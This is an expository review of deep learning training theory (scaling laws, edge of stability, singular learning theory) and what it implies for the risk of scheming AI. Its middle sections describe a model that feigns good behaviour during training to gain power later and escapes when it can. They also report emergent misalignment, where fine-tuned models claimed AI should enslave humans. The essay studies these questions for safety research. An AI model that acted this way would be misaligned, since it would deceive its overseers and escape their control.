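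Researchers discovered scaling laws by measuring the loss of many networks. They found that loss falls as a power of the computing budget, the amount of data or the number of parameters. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Developers use the laws to divide a budget between a larger network and more data, which improves both cost and performance. Theorists have proposed several explanations, most of them based on structure in the data, but none can reliably predict the exponent in advance. The laws are therefore only weak evidence that fundamental theory is useful.

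Data attribution has a clearer connection with safety. The aim is to find which training examples are most responsible for something a model does. In principle, researchers could remove examples and retrain, but this is far too expensive to do for each one. A cheaper method treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near some reference point. The effect of one example on another prediction then depends on a single number, the neural tangent kernel:

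K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

∇f(x) lists how much the output on input x changes when each parameter moves slightly. For the two-weight model, this list is the input itself, so the kernel of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1. In the first step from (0, 0), the step size was 0.25 and the prediction was too low by 2, so the prediction on (1, 0) should rise by 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, which it did. The kernel of (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero, so training on (1, 1) never changes the prediction on (1, −1).

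A developer who found a harmful habit in a model could use attribution to look for the data behind it, though the linear approximation is inexact for a large network. Biderman and colleagues point out that asking what would happen after reshuffling the data and retraining is different from asking how each example affected this particular model. Researchers often confuse the two questions, which can have different answers because examples from late in a run have more influence. Simon and colleagues list attribution among the practical benefits of theory rather than the safety benefits, but it seems fair to call it a possible safety tool.

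The edge of stability bears more directly on why training reaches one solution rather than another. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature k, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk. If k is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away on the other side.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and its one training example has input 1 and correct answer 1. With squared error, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. At these minima the greatest curvature is 2(a² + b²), because the product ab has slope b as a changes and slope a as b changes. The curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 0.25). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2/0.1 = 20, so it can settle at the first solution but not at the second.

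A run that starts at (4, 0.26), right beside the second solution, moves away from it. The product ab starts at 1.04, then goes to 0.91, 1.20, 0.57 and 1.95. The swings keep growing until the eighth step happens to land near (0.64, 1.33), where the curvature is much lower, and the run then settles near (0.73, 1.38). A developer who chose the step size only for speed would have ruled out the sharper solution without knowing it.

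Large networks behave in a related way. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which three kinds of network learned to classify small images by gradient descent on the full dataset. For each step size η tested, the greatest curvature rose during training and then hovered near 2/η. Theorists can explain that it stops there because the oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions. For several optimisers, they can now closely approximate the whole path of training as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. But this work assumes full batches and has not yet been fully extended to SGD and Adam.

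The solutions (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) compute exactly the same function, so the step size affects which one training reaches but not how the model behaves. The result would matter a great deal for safety if scheming solutions were usually sharper or flatter than honest ones, but how curvature affects features and generalisation is an open problem.

| Result | How researchers reached it | What it has improved |
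|---|---|---|
| Maximal update parametrisation | Mathematics of infinitely wide networks | Cost of tuning large models |
| Scaling laws | Measurements across many networks | Cost and performance |
| Kernel-based data attribution | Mathematics of linearised networks | Diagnosis of trained models, with a possible safety use |
| Edge of stability | Measurements of curvature, explained later | Understanding of step sizes |

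None of the four is an established safety gain, and some people would consider cheaper and better training a drawback of the work. But they show that studying training can produce results that hold for large models, which was not obvious ten years ago.

### Is a general theory possible?

Simon and colleagues see such results as pieces of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They are optimistic partly because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access. They give five reasons to think something simpler underlies that complexity: simplifying limits, empirical laws, the theory of hyperparameters, solvable models, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

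The product ab is the smallest example of a deep linear network, a solvable model with several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, theorists can solve the network's training exactly. The network learns one pattern linking inputs to outputs at a time, starting with the strongest. If the weights start very close to zero, it learns a pattern three times as strong in roughly a third of the time. This resembles the simplicity bias of ordinary networks, so the solvable case seems to be a useful guide to them.

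Simon and colleagues give two examples of behaviour that recurs across different networks. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and there is evidence that language models' internal representations become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. If very different networks converge, a theory can ignore most of what distinguishes them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the amount of convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

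Many people doubt that this research will produce a theory, since competent researchers have been trying for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that there is now far more to measure and many more people measuring it, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a good argument against the view that a theory is impossible, but it offers less reassurance to anyone who needs one soon.

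They also concede that the models theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model, and that building up to one will take considerable time. In the near term they hope for "local theories" of small parts of the system, such as μP, and the record so far supports that hope. But premise 3 requires predicting which solution a run will reach, and a theory of how step sizes scale can be correct and useful without doing that. The local theories show that the field is making progress, but they are much weaker evidence that it will arrive at a theory of the whole model.

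A third objection is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to explain it. Their reply to this objection is the least convincing for safety. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of high-level behaviour to psychology, with interpretability connecting the other two. They hope that learning mechanics can help by testing assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity. This would be valuable, but scheming belongs to the psychology, which they describe as the level farthest from their own theory. The safety case therefore depends on connecting the physics to the biology and the biology to the psychology, and both connections are still mostly missing.

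In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen gives a reason to think the connections may be hard to make. Mature sciences can usually assign a question to one level, such as the atom or the cell. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the optimiser, the data or some combination. Nguyen also raises the possibility that a network's computation has no short description that a person could understand.

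Nguyen counts infinite-width limits and scaling laws as predictive frameworks that extend well beyond the cases that produced them. The failures he lists are more worrying for safety. Researchers often cannot use existing theory to predict when a network will generalise or remain reliable, and they have no robust general way to tell when an input is too unlike the training data. He also sees routes to reliability other than theory. By careful testing and monitoring, doctors often get dependable results from treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand, though this approach works less well for a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

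## Safety claims that depend on which solution gradient descent finds

Researchers who agree about how neural networks are trained can still disagree widely about whether training will produce schemers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a probability of about 25% that a model will be a schemer if it is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained with today's standard methods. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (Wheaton) argues for less than 1%, and *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) suggests 0.1% or less. The estimates aren't for exactly the same event, but much of the gap comes from different beliefs about inductive bias.

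A schemer and an honest model can behave identically in training and so have the same training loss. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares this to an experiment with coloured shapes. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and the experimenters then swap the colours. Sorting by colour and sorting by form both fit the training data perfectly, yet the network consistently sorts by colour. Hubinger thinks scheming raises the same kind of question with higher stakes, and he expects gradient descent to favour the schemer by default.

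### Counting goals

The usual argument for expecting schemers is that there are more possible schemers than honest models. Almost any long-term goal, such as maximizing the number of gold coins, paperclips or stamps, gives a model a reason to behave well in training if that helps it gain power later. An honest model that performs equally well needs a much more specific goal. By this argument, without other information, we should expect training to find a schemer.

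Carlsmith does not rely on this strict version, because training might be more likely to produce one kind of model regardless of how many there are of each. He relies instead on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so he gives the possibility substantial weight until someone explains why training wouldn't produce one. He admits that this argument is informal, and it also depends on scheming being a good strategy. He doubts that it is, since training might keep changing a model's goals no matter how well the model behaved.

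Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Networks trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples generalise to new problems, but by the same reasoning they should fail. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and a function that fits the examples can give any answer to the other pairs, so nearly all such functions fail on new problems.

The bad solutions are also within reach. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new inputs, even though their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds. SGD somehow avoids these solutions, so counting the possible functions is a poor way to predict what it will find.

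A common reply, also made in the comments on their essay, is to count parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose each setting of a network is a string of 20 bits. If a rule needs 5 of those bits, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings implement the rule. A rule that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free and has only 32 settings. Each extra bit a rule needs halves the number of settings that implement it. Addition needs far fewer bits than an arbitrary table of answers, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

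This reply defends counting arguments against the parody, but it makes the original argument for scheming much less secure. Besides the number of possible goals, we now need to know how many bits it takes to specify a schemer compared with an honest model.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a related point using Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. The chance is therefore undefined until we specify how the chord is chosen. Counting possible AI goals has the same problem, because training does not draw goals from a list.

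A commenter on the post objects that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The author replies that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would give the animal legs, yet it is not hard for a selection process to produce legs. The author still accepts that such counts are some evidence, though weaker the further they are from how training works. This seems more reasonable than Belrose and Pope's view that such counts are no evidence.

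### Simplicity, measured in bits

Suppose there are 1,000 scheming solutions for each intended one, and that a solution's chance of being found halves with each extra bit needed to specify it. If each scheming solution needs 20 more bits than the intended one, it is 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, as likely to be found. All 1,000 together are about a thousandth as likely, so gradient descent would almost always find the intended solution. If each needs only 5 more bits, it is 1/32 as likely, and gradient descent would be about 31 times as likely to find a scheming solution as the intended one.

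| Extra bits for each scheming solution | Combined weight of 1,000 schemers, if the intended solution has weight 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00095 | Intended solution ahead by about 1,050 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 | Almost even |
| 5 | 31 | Scheming ahead by about 31 to 1 |
| −5 | 32,000 | Scheming ahead by 32,000 to 1 |

The last row is there because a schemer might be simpler than an honest model. Hubinger imagines a model made up of knowledge of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the goal differs. The schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, while the honest model has to encode whatever its developers wanted, which may be complicated.

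Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. Both models have to represent concepts such as honesty to do well in training, so the honest model needs extra parameters only to specify which concept its goal refers to. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the honest model's more complicated goal needs at most about 50 extra parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

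But in the toy calculation, 50 bits would be decisive, because they would multiply the schemers' weight by 2⁵⁰. Carlsmith gets a different answer because he has another mechanism in mind, in which simplicity helps a model by freeing parameters that it can use to get more reward elsewhere. Fifty spare parameters out of a trillion would add almost no reward. If training instead finds solutions in proportion to how many parameter settings implement them, each bit doubles a solution's weight.

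This is a disagreement about how training works, and a good theory could settle it. The theory would have to specify which kind of complexity training penalises and how strongly. For example, if each extra bit cut a solution's weight by 30% instead of half, then with 20 extra bits per schemer, the intended solution's lead would shrink from 1,050 to 1 to about 1.25 to 1. Researchers would also have to estimate the difference in complexity between a schemer and an honest model, which nobody yet knows how to do.

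Candidates for the relevant measure of complexity include the length of the shortest program that does the same thing as the network (Kolmogorov complexity), the number of parameters the network uses, and the learning coefficient from singular learning theory. Carlsmith cites experiments suggesting that randomly chosen weights compute simple functions more often than complicated ones, though he has not examined this work in depth. Belrose would be shocked if the simplicity that networks favour had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

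Belrose and Pope point to a different bias: networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is some evidence against scheming, but it is not very strong, because language models already learn to respond sharply to small cues when the training data require it, such as a "not" that reverses the meaning of a request.

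### The cost of extra reasoning

Scheming also takes extra computation. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to stop behaving well. An honest model can do the task without either step. Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, meaning that they need more computation for each input.

Carlsmith compares this speed disadvantage with the simplicity advantage. Suppose a model can do at most 10,000 sequential steps of reasoning on each input and uses ten of them, or 0.1%, to decide to behave well. He estimates that representing a whole concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of reasoning steps is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters, so he guesses that training would favor the more complicated goal.

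He calls this a toy calculation, and its weakest step is the comparison of percentages. A model might be short of parameters but have plenty of time, or the reverse. It might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, in which case scheming would barely slow it down. Nobody has established how training trades off parameters against computation, either.

If Carlsmith is right that speed matters more, even a large excess of possible schemers might not be a problem. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for each honest one. If each gradient update ruled out half of the remaining schemers, 100 updates would remove that excess, and large training runs have far more. But updates can rule out schemers only if scheming makes performance measurably worse, so no number of updates would help if both kinds of model were rewarded equally.

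Developers could try to increase the penalty by giving models less time or making them write out their plans in a form people can read, as Carlsmith suggests. Hubinger doubts that strong pressure of this kind would be practical, because developers build larger models in order to use more computation. He also cites translation models that performed worst on new data when they were only just large enough to fit the training data. That evidence concerns model size, so it does not show that mild time pressure would greatly worsen a large model's performance.

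### Does the order of learning matter?

The calculation in bits treats training as if it compared all the available solutions and chose among them by weight. Training actually goes through a sequence of networks, and what a network learns early might restrict which solutions it can reach later. Hubinger calls this path dependence. When it is high, similar runs can end with very different solutions instead of essentially the same one.

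His story for high path dependence begins with a model that has learned rough substitutes for the intended goal, like the agent that learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. As training continues, the model learns about the world, including that it is in training and what its developers want. It then has information about the intended goal that it doesn't use, and gradient descent can improve its performance by making it use that information.

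One way is to correct the substitutes one at a time until they match what the developers want. Hubinger thinks this takes too long, because each correction helps less than the one before. A second way is to make the model aim at whatever it believes its developers want, but this requires a very exact definition of whose wishes count and how to read them. The third way is to extend one of the existing substitutes into a long-term goal, so that the model can work out that it should behave well for now. Hubinger considers this the shortest route and the fastest way to improve performance. After that, further training does little to change the model's goal, since any long-term goal would produce the same behaviour.

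Carlsmith objects that gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. A model with a half-formed long-term goal, but no reasoning that connects the goal to training, might perform worse than before. Until the model understands that it is in training, gradient descent will also select against any long-term goal that makes it sacrifice reward. Gradient descent may therefore be unable to follow Hubinger's route in practice, even if the route is short.

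There is evidence for both high and low path dependence. Hubinger cites repeated fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, on the same data. The resulting models generalised almost identically on some tests and very differently on others. He also cites networks that do poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settle on exactly the right algorithm. In other research, gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as they would turn up among randomly drawn weights that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence in 2022.

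The later experiments with random seeds also suggest the same for larger language models, though only on ordinary text. UK AISI notes some evidence that early training irreversibly shapes a network's inductive biases, although nobody has studied this systematically.

If path dependence is high, developers could inspect a model early, while it has only crude substitutes for goals and no reason to hide them, and correct it then. If path dependence is low, later training might undo the correction, and developers would have to change the data, the architecture or the learning rule. In both cases, waiting until a scheming model is caught seems like a poor plan. Hubinger expects retraining to mostly make such a model more careful about when to misbehave, because that is a smaller change than becoming honest.

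### Emergent misalignment

Much of this debate is hypothetical because nobody has a large collection of naturally occurring schemers to study. Researchers can, however, test the case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

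At least two solutions fit the training data. In the narrow one, the model writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before. In the broad one, it becomes a generally malicious assistant that also writes insecure code. The data don't rule out the narrow solution, just as the two-weight example didn't rule out (1, 1) or (2, 0).

The broad solution may be simpler. "Be malicious" is a shorter instruction than "be malicious, but only when writing code", and the model has already learned from pretraining what malicious characters are like. If so, emergent misalignment is an example of the simplicity argument in a real language model. But a short description in English need not correspond to a small change in the network's weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects, and that they cannot test the rival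 explanations against one another.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules to look for a narrow solution, in which the model learns the training task equally well but behaves better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. This suggests that the path training takes has little effect on whether it reaches the broad solution, at least for the schedules they tried, though a narrow solution may still exist.

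The starting point mattered more. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to that question would become. They also found that the more the model's internal activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two, which is roughly what the neural tangent kernel would lead us to expect. Both findings are correlations, but they come closer than the counting argument to the kind of prediction a theory of training should provide.

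*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the phenomenon occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when the fine-tuning trains only a tiny add-on to the network. However, the measured amount of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual measure also does not separate malice from a general loss of ability, so a model that has only become worse at answering questions may look misaligned.

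*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it much more brittle than earlier work suggested. A few good examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from response length, which differed between the datasets. When the experimenters evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the model could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A theory that attributed the quick recovery to the simplicity of good behaviour would therefore have been explaining what was mostly an artifact of the datasets.

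Unlike a schemer, a model with emergent misalignment gives bad answers openly, so researchers can measure them. The results show that inductive bias can determine whether a real model is safe outside its training data, but they provide little evidence about whether that bias favours hidden long-term goals.

### Could experiments settle this without a theory?

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experiment, and they corrected the finding by experiment too. One could conclude that safety researchers should train many models, see which solutions they reach, and leave the theory to others. The comments on Belrose and Pope's essay include a good example. The agent that moved right instead of seeking the coin stopped doing so when experimenters put the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes. They did not need to know how strong the agent's simplicity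 bias was to find this out.

Open Philanthropy's research guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), largely agrees about today's language models. It prefers thorough experiments to mathematics wherever experiments can answer the question. Carlsmith is also more enthusiastic about empirical work than further theory, and he suggests experiments on path dependence and on SGD's biases toward simplicity and speed.

The guide argues for theory because experiments alone cannot answer some questions. Nobody can try every input to a large model, and the number of possible inputs and outputs that matter will grow as models become more capable. Researchers may also have good reason to distrust what an advanced model tells them. According to the guide, the debate about scheming has so far lacked strong theoretical foundations, and theories of inductive bias might supply them in a form that still applies to superintelligent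 systems.

The toy calculation shows why extrapolation is hard. Suppose that in a small model a scheming solution needs 20 more bits than an intended one, and that the difference shrinks by 5 bits each time the model becomes ten times larger. There are still 1,000 scheming solutions for each intended one. Training would then produce a schemer in about 0.1% of runs at the first size, 3% at the second, 49% at the third and 97% at the fourth. Someone who had tested only the first two sizes might reasonably conclude that scheming was rare.

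A careful experimenter might notice the trend but would find it hard to measure. At the smallest size, finding one schemer would take about 1,000 training runs on average, and the experimenter would need a reliable way to recognise it. The forecast would also fail if the penalty in bits stopped falling steadily. A theory of why it fell could give some warning of that.

A theory of inductive bias only helps if it is correct for models nobody has built yet, and researchers can test it only through experiments on existing models. Open Philanthropy therefore asks applicants to check theoretical claims in toy models first and in real language models as early as possible. The best argument for such a theory is that it could help researchers learn more from these experiments. This argument is strongest for scheming, because waiting to see whether a full-scale model schemes could be disastrous.

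## Singular learning theory: the learning coefficient and the free energy formula

A theory of inductive bias has to specify which kind of complexity training penalises and how strongly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) does both, but for an idealised learner that uses Bayes' rule instead of gradients. It measures complexity by a number λ, the learning coefficient. If two solutions fit the data equally well but one has a λ higher by 1, then after n examples the Bayesian learner assigns the solution with the higher λ roughly 1/n of the other's probability.

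### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and a small move in any direction changes the predictions. Statisticians check the second condition with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the predictions respond to small moves in each direction. The loss landscape of a regular model is bowl-shaped around its single best setting.

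The two-weight model is not regular if its inputs are always pairs of equal numbers. Moving along its line of best settings, w1 + w2 = 2, leaves every prediction unchanged, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. Statisticians call such a model singular. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) classes neural networks as singular, along with almost every other model that extracts hidden structure from data.

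The best settings can also form lines or surfaces that cross. For example, if the correct answer is always 0, the earlier model that multiplies its input by a and then by b is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The best settings are then two lines that cross at (0, 0). At the crossing, we can change either weight without losing accuracy, though not both at once, while at (0.5, 0) we can change only a.

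Large networks have many freedoms like these. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. The mathematician Daniel Murfet tells Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, that this sort of freedom is boring because it exists throughout the parameter space. The theory is interesting because other freedoms differ from one solution to another. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values. A solution that needs fewer neurons can therefore leave more weights free.

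### Why the number of good settings matters

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings. The prior might be uniform over some range of weights. After each example, the learner multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that setting gave to the example, then rescales the results to sum to one. The distribution after n examples is the posterior.

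Since the loss is a negative log probability, the posterior probability of a setting with average loss L after n examples is its prior times e^(−nL), before the rescaling. If two settings start out equally likely and one has an average loss 0.01 higher, then after 1,000 examples that one is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. But a million settings with the higher loss would together be about 45 times as likely as one setting with the lower loss. The posterior probability of a region therefore depends on both how low the loss of its settings is and how many settings it contains.

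To count them, we use the excess error K(w), which is the expected loss of the setting w on a new example minus the lowest expected loss of any setting. It is zero at the best settings and positive everywhere else.

### The volume law

Suppose we choose a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of all the settings whose excess error is below it, weighting them by the prior. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and Watanabe shows that it follows the law

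V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and the logarithmic factor disappears when m is 1. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more settings remain at a strict tolerance.

The simplest example is a bowl with two parameters, K = u² + v². The settings with K below ε fill a circle of radius √ε, which has area πε, so λ is 1.

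For the two-weight model with equal inputs, K is proportional to (u + v)², where u and v are the offsets of the two weights from (1, 1). The settings with K below ε form a strip along the line of perfect settings. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly changes with ε, so λ is 1/2. Constant factors in K affect c but not λ.

If a model predicts a² times its input and the correct answer is always 0, its squared error is proportional to a⁴, so we can take K = a⁴. Then K < ε when a is within ε^(1/4) of zero. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

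The product model with correct answer 0 gives K = u²v². Its good settings lie close to one of the two axes. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the area of these settings is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

| Excess error K | Perfect settings | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | One point | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A line | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1 |
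| u⁴ (one parameter) | One point | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u²v² | Two crossing lines | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss forms a d-dimensional bowl around the best setting. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose radii are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. Murfet's example of a singular model has ten parameters, but its loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other two parameters don't affect the loss, so λ is 8/2 = 4.

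Two rules from Watanabe reproduce some of these answers. If K is a sum of two functions of separate parameters, their λs add, so u² + v² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If K is a product of two such functions, its λ is the smaller of the two. For u²v², both λs are 1/2, so the product also has λ = 1/2, and m is 2 because they are tied.

In harder cases, mathematicians use Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which K is, near each point, a product of even powers such as s^(2k), multiplied by a factor that is never zero. The change also stretches volumes by some power s^h. Each coordinate then gives a value (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these. For u² + v², setting u = s and v = st turns K into s²(1 + t²) and stretches areas by a factor of |s|, so k and h are both 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

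Finding such coordinates for a real network is extremely difficult. Murfet recalls that working out one model used to take a PhD student. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks and for some networks with one hidden layer. For many other networks with one hidden layer, there are only upper bounds. For language models, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

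### The free energy formula

The free energy F is the score that a Bayesian uses to compare models. To calculate it, we average e^(−nL) over all settings, weighted by the prior, and take minus the logarithm. Here L is each setting's average loss on the n examples. A low free energy means that the model, including its prior, gave the data a high probability. Watanabe proves that for large n

F = n × L₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

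where L₀ is the average loss of the best setting on the same examples. The first term measures fit, and λ log n is the penalty for complexity.

The penalty comes from the volume law. Apart from the factor for the best setting, the average consists of terms of about e^(−nK(w)). Each term is close to 1 where K(w) is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 where K(w) is much larger, so the average is roughly the volume of the settings with K(w) below 1/n. This volume is proportional to n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives the second and third terms.

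This outline leaves out the random differences between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from. Near the optimal parameters of a singular model, the usual way of standardising these differences gives 0/0. They are well behaved in Hironaka's coordinates, and Watanabe shows that they affect only the bounded term of the free energy formula.

In a regular model, the penalty is (d/2) log n, which is the penalty used in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. For the two-weight model with 1,000 examples of equal inputs, the BIC penalty is log 1,000, or about 6.9, but the correct penalty is half of that. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) replaces BIC with an estimate that also works for singular models, and Murfet says statisticians have widely adopted it.

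The formula holds if some parameter setting reproduces the source of the data exactly, or if the model is regular. Neural networks are not regular, and probably no setting of a language model reproduces the true distribution of human text. When neither condition is met, a step in the proof generally fails, and Watanabe warns that the free energy can behave differently. The theorem also describes the limit as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, and it doesn't specify how many examples are enough. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tries to remedy this by deriving a version for finite n.

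### Generalisation error

The same λ determines how fast a Bayesian learner's predictions improve. The learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy from n examples to n + 1. The fit term contributes the loss of the best setting, and the complexity term contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. The learner's expected loss therefore exceeds that of the best setting by about λ/n.

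For a regular model with 1,000 parameters, λ is 500, so the excess error after 100,000 examples is about 0.005. A singular model with the same number of parameters but a λ of 50 would have an excess error of about 0.0005. This helps explain how a model with a huge number of parameters can still predict well.

But the result doesn't explain the test error of an ordinary trained network, because it is about an average over all settings, and a trained network is a single setting. Watanabe points out that in singular models, the single setting with the highest likelihood fits the training examples more closely than the average does, but predicts new ones less well. The result also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. In the coin game, a low λ couldn't be used to predict what the agent does when the coin has moved.

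### When more data changes the preferred solution

The formula also applies to the region around one solution, using that region's loss and λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a region's λ as the exponent in the volume law close to one low point of the loss landscape.

Suppose that a network has two solutions, A and B. A is simpler, with a λ of 10 against 50, but its loss is higher by 0.01. Ignoring the smaller terms, A's free energy minus B's is

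0.01n − 40 log n

The solution with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. With few examples, A's lower complexity outweighs its extra loss. But the loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n, so B eventually becomes more probable.

| Examples, n | Cost of A's extra loss | Saving from A's lower λ | Solution with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
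| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | About even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The posterior switches abruptly from A to B. The odds are e raised to the difference in free energy, so they go from about 340 to 1 in favour of A at 42,000 examples to about 220,000 to 1 in favour of B at 44,000. This is called a Bayesian phase transition. In a regular model the posterior narrows around one setting as data accumulate, but in a singular model it can jump to another region that solves the problem in a different way. Murfet describes a typical sequence of jumps in which the loss falls and λ rises, because the learner moves to solutions that are more accurate but more complex.

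Statisticians normally use the free energy to choose between separate models. Here A and B are settings of the same network, and the choice between them follows from Bayes' rule without anyone comparing them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call this internal model selection, a term from Watanabe, and apply it mainly to solutions with equal loss, where the one with the lower λ is selected.

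The coin game shows why equal loss is the worrying case. Suppose A is the rule "move right" and B is the rule "go to the coin". If the coin is sometimes in an unusual place, A has a slightly higher loss, and with enough data the posterior switches to B. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the losses are equal and the odds in favour of A are roughly n⁴⁰, so more data of the same kind makes A, the wrong rule, more likely. The values of λ are invented, and "move right" might not have the lower λ in a real network.

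The smaller terms could shift the crossover. If they favoured A by 10, for example, the crossover would come about 1,100 examples later. This is a modest shift, but the terms matter more when the differences in λ are small or there are few examples. In Murfet's experiments on a small network, the prior's contribution was large enough to matter at the sample sizes used. He also says the formula alone does not guarantee that phase transitions occur in any particular system, because the lower-order terms are poorly understood.

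In this example, n is the number of data points a Bayesian learner has seen, not the number of gradient descent steps. Whether SGD goes through the same sequence of solutions is a separate question.

### What the theory means by simplicity

According to Levine, a solution is simple in this theory if its λ is small, even if it has many parameters. Under an ordinary prior, the number of parameters d only sets an upper limit of d/2 on λ. If the two-weight model had 200 weights and its 200 inputs were always equal, its predictions would still depend only on the sum of the weights, and λ would still be 1/2.

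λ depends on the data as well. If the two-weight model also received inputs such as (1, 0), with the sum of the two inputs as the correct answer, only the weights (1, 1) would fit perfectly, and λ would rise from 1/2 to 1. The same network can therefore be singular for one source of data and regular for another.

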